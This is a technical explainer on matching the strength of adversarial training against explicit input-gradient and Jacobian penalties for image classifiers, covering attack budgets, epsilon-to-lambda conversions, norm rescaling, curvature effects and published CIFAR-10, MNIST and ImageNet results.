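# Comparing explicit penalties with adversarial training at matched strength

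## Adversarial training, explicit penalties and the problem of equal strength

Adversarial training and explicit penalties are two ways of making a neural network harder to fool with small changes to its input. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. An explicit penalty leaves the images unchanged and adds a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces. This term grows as the network becomes more sensitive to its input. Each method has a setting for strength, but the two settings have different units, so a comparison can easily use a strong version of one method and a weak version of the other.

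### Adversarial examples and accuracy under attack

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, define a successful attack on an image x as a change δ, no larger than a small number ε in some chosen norm, that makes the classifier label x + δ differently from x. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and ε is the attack budget. The budget limits the change to any single pixel value under the ℓ∞ norm, and the Euclidean length of the whole change under the ℓ2 norm. It must also be stated with its pixel scale, because 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

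Tiny attack budgets are enough to break an ordinary network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a Swin Transformer, a modern type of vision network, trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled 84.19% of the test images correctly without an attack, but none when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

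Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified budget. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

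Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem in which the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of length ε on a line. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors there but fails on every input under attack, because the attack can always move the input into an interval with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust accuracy is higher.

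### Training on attacked inputs

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training carried out on whatever the attack finds. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

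1. Start at a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size ε from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets overfitted to that attack and were not robust to PGD.

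The best-known network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture trained on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Since a better attack can only lower the figure, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

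### Penalising the input gradient

An input-gradient penalty attacks nothing. It measures how steeply the loss rises around the clean image and charges the network for the steepness. In the version that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a defence, training minimises

L(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much steepness counts beside ordinary error. If the slope is small, the reasoning goes, a small step in any direction cannot raise the loss much.

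The idea is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added such a term so that small changes in the input would change the output less. They wanted better accuracy on new, unaltered characters. They called the method double backpropagation and described it more fully in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). The name refers to the method's two passes of differentiation. As Finlay and Oberman (2019) explain in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, the first pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a second pass through that result gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, which training needs. Modern software does this automatically, but Drucker and Le Cun had to work out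 the gradients by hand, as *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) notes. That paper returned to the method's original purpose, clean accuracy.

A Jacobian penalty, such as the one in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), is one of several that are easy to confuse with a penalty on the input gradient of the loss. It acts on the derivatives of all the network's outputs, which form a matrix with one row per class, whereas the input gradient of the loss is a single vector. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the two are related by ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the raw class scores (the logits), p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. When a network is confidently right, p is close to y, so the loss gradient can be tiny even if the Jacobian is large. The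 network can then look smoother than it is, which is one way to get gradient masking, where gradients are a poor guide for attacks even though adversarial examples still exist.

Other penalties control what the Jacobian looks like. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trains the network so that its Jacobian resembles the input image. A curvature penalty discourages the gradient from changing between nearby inputs, but can leave a large, steady gradient unchanged. A logit penalty compares the scores for two versions of an image. In adversarial logit pairing, these are the clean image and an attacked copy, so the penalty itself requires an attack.

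TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, goes further in the same direction. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is ordinary training on the clean image. The second penalises the disagreement between the network's prediction f(x) on the clean image and its prediction f(x′) on the worst image that PGD can find within the budget. TRADES therefore has both an ε and a λ. Zhang and colleagues list it under "regularization" in their table of results and title its pseudocode "Adversarial training by TRADES", and both labels fit. For a comparison, the useful distinction is whether training ever evaluates the network away from the clean images.

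### Why equal settings do not give equal strength

The budget ε is a distance in pixel space, while λ sets the trade-off between error and steepness, so setting both to 0.03 does not make the two methods equally strong. The meaning of λ also varies between papers. Ross and Doshi-Velez square the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm without squaring it, and in TRADES a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The effect of λ also depends on the pixel scale. Moving from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale divides every entry of the gradient by 255 and a squared penalty by about 65,000, so a λ that worked on the first scale may have almost no effect on the second.

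Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connect the two settings by using ε for both the size of an attack and the weight of a penalty. They show that the two uses agree to first order when ε is small, but at realistic budgets the agreement is approximate. Finlay and Oberman derive a squared-gradient penalty from a softened version of the adversarial objective. Its weight, λ, combines the scale of the attack with the curvature of the loss, so it no longer corresponds to a particular attack budget.

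A defence set too weakly will lose a comparison whatever its merits, and the results table may not reveal the weak setting. Zhang and colleagues compared Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The penalised network had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031, while TRADES at its stronger setting had 84.92% and 56.61%. But the same architecture without any defence had 95.29% clean accuracy, so the penalty had not reduced clean accuracy and probably had little effect on the network. Zhang and colleagues do not report the penalty weight, λ. Their result shows that the penalty failed at one unknown value of λ, but it is very weak evidence about gradient penalties as a class.

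Five years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a gradient penalty to a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with enough weight to lower its clean accuracy from 84.19% to 77.78%. Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. The dataset, architecture, budget and penalty norm all differ from the earlier experiment, so λ alone does not explain the improvement. The result does show that the 0% in the earlier experiment was not inherent to the method.

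### What a comparison can hold equal

One option is to give both methods the same nominal budget, ε, and convert the penalty weight accordingly. This shows which method works better when both are designed for the same threat. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues come close to this by including ε = 4/255 in their penalty term. But networks trained with the same ε can still differ greatly in strength, as the TRADES results show. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at a fixed ε of 0.031. As 1/λ went from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

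Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy is more practical, because it shows which one resists attack better for the same loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The choice of baseline can determine which method does better, as Zhang and colleagues' figures for a larger CIFAR-10 network show. All robust accuracies in this table are for twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
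|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, original network | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| The same method, retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

When each network is compared with the TRADES network closest to it in clean accuracy, TRADES leads the original network by about 2 points and the retrained network by about 9. Neither pairing is obviously wrong. A single matched pair is weak evidence, and it would be better to compare each method's whole accuracy–robustness curve, traced by varying its strength.

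Matching the two networks on gradient size shows whether adversarial training still helps once both are equally sensitive at the clean images. This is the most direct test of the idea that adversarial training works by flattening the loss. It does flatten the loss, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 for a standard Swin Transformer and 37.42 for an adversarially trained one. Gradient size is an outcome of training, however, so the experimenter has to search for the penalty weight that produces a match.

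Comparing the two methods at equal training compute shows which one produces more robustness from the same amount of computation. In the ImageNet experiment, the gradient penalty took five passes through the network per batch of images, and adversarial training with three PGD steps took eight; the measured times were 1.85 and 2.94 seconds. A comparison at equal numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) therefore gives adversarial training about 60% more computation. Someone choosing a method for use may care more about compute than about any of the other quantities, but matching it does little to explain why one method wins.

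### Whether adversarial training does more than a penalty

For linear models, training for robustness can be equivalent to regularization, which means adding a penalty that restrains the model. Take a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, with labels y of +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε lowers the margin y(w·x + b) most by moving every pixel by ε, against the sign of its weight when y = +1 and with it when y = −1. This lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁ for every image, so training on attacked images is identical to training on clean ones with a penalty of ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from each margin. Here w is also the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* that adversarial training of an over-parameterised linear model includes two classic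 methods as special cases, the LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and ridge regression, which penalises their squares.

A deep network's loss is curved within the perturbation budget, and PGD can follow that curvature, while a gradient penalty at x measures only the slope at x. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, and the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the budget grew. A first-order penalty would not anticipate such attacks. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, and that simple gradient regularization also helped against iterative attacks. They add that Lyu and co-authors discussed the link between gradient penalties and adversarial training in 2015 but did not compare the two experimentally.

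So it is still an open empirical question how much of adversarial training's advantage in deep networks comes from the attacked images themselves. The 4.5-point gap on ImageNet, at clean accuracies 0.6 points apart, might come entirely from training on those images or partly from a difference in strength between the two methods. Only an experiment that rules out a difference in strength can distinguish these explanations.

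## Derivations that convert an attack budget into a penalty weight

To match an explicit penalty to adversarial training in strength, an experimenter needs to convert the attack budget ε into a penalty weight λ. The conversion is exact for linear classifiers but approximate for deep networks, where it depends on the loss that the attack maximises, the norm that limits the perturbation and the units of the pixels.

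### The exact conversion for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4), ‖w‖₁ is 7, so the worst ℓ∞ attack with a budget of ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7. If an image has a margin of 1, the attack reduces it to 0.3. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)) for a margin m, then rises by 0.241, from 0.313 to 0.554.

A gradient penalty estimates this increase from the slope at the clean image. At a margin of 1, the logistic loss changes by 0.269 per unit of margin, so the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 0.269 × 7 = 1.883 and the estimated increase is 0.1 × 1.883 = 0.188. The estimate is 22% too low because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

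Adversarial training puts the ℓ1 norm of the weights inside the logistic loss, minimising log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)). ℓ1 weight decay, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, adds the norm outside the loss and minimises log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁. How much this difference matters depends on the margin m.

| Margin before the attack | True increase in loss | First-order estimate | ε‖w‖₁ added outside the loss |
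|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.0068 | 0.0047 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.7 |
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.7 |

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that in the top row, the loss added by an attack shrinks once the classifier has a good margin, but the weight-decay penalty does not. They concluded that weight decay needs a coefficient smaller than ε, and in their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, it had to be much smaller. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of that, was already too large and left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve it.

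*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) defends weight decay with an argument that matches the bottom row of the table. While a classifier still fits its data poorly, the loss is nearly linear, and the norm acts as if it were added outside the loss. The paper argues that this describes much of training at ε = 0.25, and that careful tuning of λ can handle the rest. The table is consistent with both positions because the size of the error depends on the margin. An input-gradient penalty avoids most of the problem because the gradient includes the slope of the loss, so the penalty shrinks as the margin grows.

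In one linear problem, the norm does belong outside the loss. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) restates a linear regression result in which an adversary perturbs the whole table of training inputs, within a limit λ on a suitable matrix norm. If the loss is a norm of the prediction errors, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus λ times a norm of the weights, at any budget. But this adversary has one budget for the entire training set, whereas adversarial training allows a perturbation of size ε on every image.

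### The first-order formula for deep networks

For a deep network, the derivation starts from a Taylor expansion. Near a clean image x, the loss after a small change δ is roughly L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ. The adversary chooses δ within the budget to maximize the second term.

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Each pixel value then contributes ε times the absolute size of its entry, and the total is ε‖∇L‖₁.
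- Under an ℓ2 budget, the best choice is a step of length ε straight along the gradient, which gives ε‖∇L‖₂.

In the worked example, the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.883 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.345, so a budget of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.188 under ℓ∞ and 0.134 under ℓ2. The dual norm, written ‖·‖\*, is the norm that gives this largest first-order increase: ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. In general,

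maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\*

If training uses attacked images only, as in Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the matching penalty weight is therefore λ = ε. Many training schemes instead average the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one. The clean half contributes no gradient term, which leaves

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖\*

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that, for small ε, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked losses amounts to penalising the dual norm with weight ε/2. A penalty weight of 4/255 thus corresponds to a budget of 4/255 if adversarial training uses only attacked images, and to 8/255 if it mixes them equally with clean ones. Overlooking the mixture would set one of the methods at half or double the intended strength.

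### Rescaling a budget for a different norm

An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 is far smaller than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, because the ℓ2 norm measures the length of the whole perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert between norms with

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

where d is the number of pixel values. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by ε_∞ has exactly this length in the ℓp norm. For CIFAR-10, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.031 × 55.4, or about 1.74. The weight on an unsquared gradient penalty rescales in the same way: moving from the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm multiplies it by √d.

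The formula equates the typical change per pixel, but the two attacks can still raise the loss by different amounts. An ℓ2 ball of the converted size contains every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget allows, so the ℓ2 attack is at least as strong. To first order, the two attacks raise the loss equally only if all the gradient's entries have the same absolute value. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the ℓ2 attack raises the loss about 25% more.

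The discrepancy can be larger in real networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 mentioned earlier, and they also report an average ℓ2 norm of 28.7 for a standard Swin Transformer. The ratio is about 136, whereas √d for their images is 388. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of images, but it suggests that the converted ℓ2 attack would do nearly three times the first-order damage of the ℓ∞ attack. To equalize the damage, an experimenter can measure both norms on the network itself and use their ratio instead of √d.

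### Why a squared penalty has no single equivalent budget

Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty squares the gradient norm, so no single ε corresponds to it. If g is the dual norm of the gradient at one image, a small decrease in g lowers the penalty εg by ε times that decrease and the penalty (λ/2)g² by λg times it. These reductions are equal only when ε = λg. With λ = 1, the equivalent budget is 0.01 for an image with g = 0.01 and 0.5 for an image with g = 0.5. The squared penalty therefore puts the most weight on images where the loss is steepest, and the equivalent budget shrinks for every image as training flattens the loss.

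Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty by changing the adversary's problem. In their notation, v is the change to the image and δ sets the scale of the attack. They replace the hard limit on the size of v with a term, ‖v‖²/(2δ), that they subtract from the adversary's gain. The adversary can then make a change of any size, but the subtracted term grows with the change. If the loss is linear, the net gain is g‖v‖ − ‖v‖²/(2δ), which is largest at ‖v‖ = δg, where it equals (δ/2)g². This is a squared penalty with λ = δ, and δg is the image-by-image budget just described.

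Real losses bend, and an upward bend rewards larger attacks. Finlay and Oberman let C stand for the greatest upward curvature of the loss at any input and show that the softened adversarial loss is at most

L(x) + (λ/2)‖∇L(x)‖\*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

provided that δ is less than 1/C. For an attack scale of δ = 0.1, a flat loss gives λ = 0.1. A curvature of C = 5 gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and C = 9 gives 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. At C = 10 the bound breaks down, because the loss can then bend upwards as fast as the charge grows.

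The same attack can therefore require penalty weights that differ tenfold, depending on curvature that the experimenter usually does not know. Solving for δ gives δ = λ/(1 + λC), which also depends on that unknown curvature. A weight of λ = 1 corresponds to an attack scale of 0.1 if C is 9 and 0.5 if C is 1. If training with the penalty also reduces the curvature, a fixed λ represents a steadily larger attack during training. Finlay and Oberman remark that nobody needs to know δ or C, since λ absorbs them both. That is convenient for tuning λ by trial and error, but it removes the link to an attack budget that a matched comparison needs.

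The result is also only an upper bound. Because C is a maximum over all inputs, one sharply curved spot can inflate λ everywhere. The derivation assumes a twice-differentiable network, but Finlay and Oberman report results for networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and are not differentiable at zero.

Readers who take formulas straight from Finlay and Oberman's paper should watch for three details:

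- For the ordinary hard limit on attack size, the text prints a penalty weight of 1/δ, where the Taylor expansion gives δ. At a budget of 8/255 the correct weight is 0.031 and the printed one is 31.9, about a thousand times too large. The printed version would also make the penalty heavier as the attack became weaker, so it is presumably a slip.
- The text allows Cε² for the bend in the loss over a distance ε. The published formula for λ follows from ½Cε², the usual Taylor remainder. With the printed allowance, the denominator would be 1 − 2δC.
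- To save computation, Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient norm by taking a short step and measuring the change in the loss. For the squared ℓ1 penalty, the step direction is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is presumably the number of pixel values. Taken literally, the result estimates ‖∇L‖₁²/N. On CIFAR-10 this would make the penalty 3,072 times weaker than its λ suggests, unless the code restores the factor.

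The short step also evaluates the network slightly away from the clean image, so the estimate includes some curvature as well as slope. Finlay and Oberman regard this as an advantage, because it discourages curvature that an exact gradient penalty would miss. Their method is therefore not a purely first-order penalty, even though its formula looks like one.

### Attacks on the class scores and penalties on the Jacobian

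The conversions above assume that the adversary maximises the classification loss. Roth and colleagues analyse an adversary who instead pushes the network's raw class scores, f(x), as far as possible from their values on the clean image. The matching penalty acts on the operator norm ‖J‖ₚ,q, where J is the Jacobian of those scores. This norm is the largest change in the scores, measured in the ℓq norm, that an input change of ℓp norm 1 can produce in the linearised network. When p = q = 2, it is the largest singular value of J.

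Their theorem establishes that adversarial training and operator-norm regularization are equivalent under these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole ball of radius ε around the image lies inside one linear region.
- The step size of PGD goes to infinity, so that every step lands on the edge of the ball.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and attacked class scores, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.

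Within one linear region, f(x + δ) − f(x) is exactly Jδ, so the largest distance the adversary can move the output is ε‖J‖ₚ,q. If the training loss weights this distance by λ, the equivalent Jacobian penalty has weight λε. If the loss squares the distance, the weight is λε². For λ = 1 and ε = 0.03, these weights are 0.03 and 0.0009.

The step-size condition makes the two methods perform the same computation. With an infinite step, each PGD update lands on the edge of the ball in the latest gradient direction, regardless of the previous position. The updates then match those of the power method, a standard way to find the direction a matrix stretches most. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and then by J's transpose. Suppose J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. A vector that starts with equal parts of both has them in the ratio 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two.

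Despite the equivalence, either method may fail to find the true maximum. For ℓ∞ attacks with an ℓ2 distance between scores, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is easy to compute but converts less precisely. In a ten-class problem, this norm can be anywhere from 1 to about 3.2 times the largest singular value, so the equivalent budget is uncertain by the same factor.

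Roth and colleagues use their theorem to explain why input-gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks. The input gradient comes from a single backward pass that starts from a direction set by the loss, and it need not point in the direction that the network stretches most. This objection holds for an adversary who attacks the class scores. But the Taylor expansion shows that an adversary who maximises the classification loss with a very small budget can do no better than follow the input gradient. The two derivations do not contradict each other, because they concern different attacks.

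The second term of TRADES compares the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. It is smallest when the two images are identical, so its slope there is zero and, for small budgets, it grows with ε² instead of ε. Because the term has no first-order part corresponding to the input gradient of the classification loss, an experimenter who wants to match TRADES with a penalty on clean images should start from the Jacobian of the predictions.

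### Pixel units and loss weights in published experiments

Most image classifiers receive normalised inputs, computed by subtracting the mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. A budget of ε on the 0–1 pixel scale becomes ε/σ on the normalised scale, and the gradient with respect to the normalised input is σ times the gradient with respect to the original pixels. The product of budget and gradient norm is therefore the same on either scale, provided that both quantities are measured on the same scale.

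The ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues shows how a published ε can differ from the budget that the loss implies. Their objective is

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225

Dividing ε by σ is the correct conversion for normalised inputs, but the weights 0.8 and 1.2 also change the penalty's relative strength. Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 gives the clean loss a weight of 1 and the penalty a weight of 1.5 · ε/σ, so the first-order equivalent budget is 1.5 × 4/255 = 6/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published formula. Rescaling the objective should hardly affect training, because their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients.

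The same calculation applies to their other experiments:

| Experiment | Weight on the loss | Weight on the penalty | First-order equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4/255 |
| Swin Transformer, main result | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6/255 |
| Swin Transformer, strongest reported setting | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9.3/255 |

The last row assumes that the penalty still includes the factor ε/σ, which the formula printed with that experiment leaves out. Raising the penalty weight by 17%, from 1.2 to 1.4, raises the equivalent budget by 56% because the weight on the ordinary loss falls at the same time.

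The adversarially trained Swin Transformer in the main comparison used a budget of 4/255, so the penalty was stronger to first order than the adversarial training. The network trained with the penalty was still less robust to attacks at 4/255. Therefore, too small a first-order weight cannot explain the 4.5-point gap. The ResNet-50 comparison, by contrast, matches the budgets to first order.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give training strengths in normalised units, with σ of about 0.2, but give the budgets of their test attacks as percentages of the pixel range. A training strength of ε = 0.1 in their plots is therefore 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, or about 5/255. The factor of one half in Proposition 3 reduces the penalty weight to 0.01 for a gradient with respect to 0–1 pixels. Using 0.1 as the weight on that gradient would make the penalty ten times too strong.

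### A penalty weight that changes during training

Every conversion so far assumes a fixed λ. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, present a method in which λ varies and training never differentiates with respect to the input. The method uses the fact that, on a given input, a ReLU layer acts as the identity plus a simple correction built from a reflection. At each ReLU layer, it takes the part of the signal that the ReLU removed and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This produces one vector φ of class scores for each ReLU layer. The penalty R adds a random multiple γφ to the network's scores and penalizes any change in the prediction.

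Johnson and Rim reset the penalty weight at every training step k:

λₖ = 0.01 × (current loss)/(current value of R)

With this rule, the penalty term always equals 1% of the current loss. If the loss is 0.5 and R is 2, λ is 0.0025; if the loss later drops to 0.01 and R to 0.5, λ is 0.0002. Multiplying R by ten would divide λ by ten and leave training unchanged. λ therefore has no fixed value to convert into an ε, and recording its values during training would not supply one. The penalty perturbs class scores by a random amount γ. Johnson and Rim stress that γ is not a perturbation radius, and nothing in the formula measures a distance in pixel space. They state that they trained all the defended networks at a budget of 0.075, but the penalty has no budget, so this figure can only apply to the networks trained with PGD.

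That 0.075 is in another unit, a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9.2, so the budget is about 0.69 in absolute terms. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it comes to 0.025 per pixel, or roughly 6/255. A reader who took 0.075 for an ℓ∞ budget would get about 19/255 per pixel.

Without a conversion, we can compare penalties and adversarial training only by their results. Johnson and Rim test their networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, over a range of relative ℓ2 budgets.

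| Relative ℓ2 budget | No defence | Low-rank penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches three-step PGD training at budgets up to 0.02, but attacks that weak can't tell the defences apart, since even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy at 0.02. Under a much stronger attack, at 0.150, 40-step PGD training beats the penalty by almost 16 points. The penalty does protect the network, using about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but this has been shown only on MNIST, and nobody can state the penalty's strength as an attack budget.

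### Large budgets and curved losses

These conversions use a first-order Taylor expansion of the loss. The second-order term they omit is ½ε²κ, where ε is the attack budget and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the attack. For the linear classifier with weights (3, −4), κ is 9.63 at a margin of 1. With a budget of 0.1, the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is 0.188, and the second-order term adds 0.048. The total of 0.236 is close to the true increase of 0.241. With a budget of 0.5, the true increase is 2.27 and the first-order estimate is only 0.94.

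The ratio of the neglected curvature term to the slope term is εκ/(2g), so the first-order conversion is reliable only while ε is well below 2g/κ, which is 0.39 in this example. A gradient penalty reduces the slope g. Unless the curvature κ falls by at least the same proportion, the penalty makes the conversion less accurate.

Finlay and Oberman make the role of curvature explicit in a bound on robustness. They use a loss equal to the highest wrong class score minus the correct one, so a correctly classified image has a lead, the amount by which the correct score is ahead. No perturbation of size up to ε can change the label to a wrong one if

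(lead − ω(ε)) / ‖∇L(x)‖\* ≥ ε

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the straight-line approximation can make within that distance. Take a lead of 1, a gradient norm of 10 and a budget of 0.05. If ω is 0.3, the left side is 0.07 and the image is safe. If ω is 0.6, it is 0.04 and the guarantee disappears, although the gradient has not changed.

ω can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, and some test images violate the estimated bound. Their simpler bound, the lead divided by the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, does not require ω, but it gave no guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks in their experiments.

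A first-order conversion matches a penalty to the increase in loss that an attack causes, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the attack changes the label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant leaves its decisions unchanged but changes its cross-entropy loss, and so changes how much an attack raises that loss. Two networks can therefore label every input identically, and have the same robust accuracy, but have different gradient penalties.

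A small gradient at the clean image can be especially misleading in a ReLU network, because the class scores are linear within each region and bend only at the boundaries between regions. The loss can still be high just across a boundary. Roth and colleagues argue that their equivalence holds approximately beyond a single region, as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant. Proving this would require accounting for how much each boundary crossing changes the Jacobian, which they leave to future work.

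According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, adversarial directions tend to have high curvature, so averaging over random directions can also underestimate the curvature along the path of an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose along that path even in their robust networks, and rose faster in the one trained with a penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a close match between first-order predictions and experiments, but their test attacks were 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

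## Experiments that vary both strengths and compare the resulting curves

An experimenter can compare the two methods without converting ε into λ by training the same architecture with each method at many strengths, from weak to strong, and plotting the clean and robust accuracy of every network. Each method then produces a curve. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran such a sweep and found that the curves nearly coincide. Finlay and Oberman tested far fewer settings, at larger attack budgets, and got better results with adversarial training.

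### A sweep in which the curves nearly coincide

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and one small convolutional network, with six convolutional layers of 64 channels and a final fully connected layer. Only the training method and its strength changed. They compared:

- penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the input gradient, without squaring
- adversarial training with single-step ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks
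- adversarial training with seven-step PGD, where each step covered a fifth of the budget
- a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the gradients of the class scores.

They then attacked every network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range and recorded its vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed. A network that always gives the same answer has zero vulnerability, so vulnerability is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. Clean accuracy minus vulnerability is a lower limit on robust accuracy under the same attack, because some of the changed labels were already wrong.

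When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted gradient size, vulnerability and clean accuracy against training strength, the curves for each gradient penalty closely matched those for single-step adversarial training with the corresponding norm. The PGD curves looked much the same. Once the strengths were rescaled for the norm, the curves for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions nearly coincided too.

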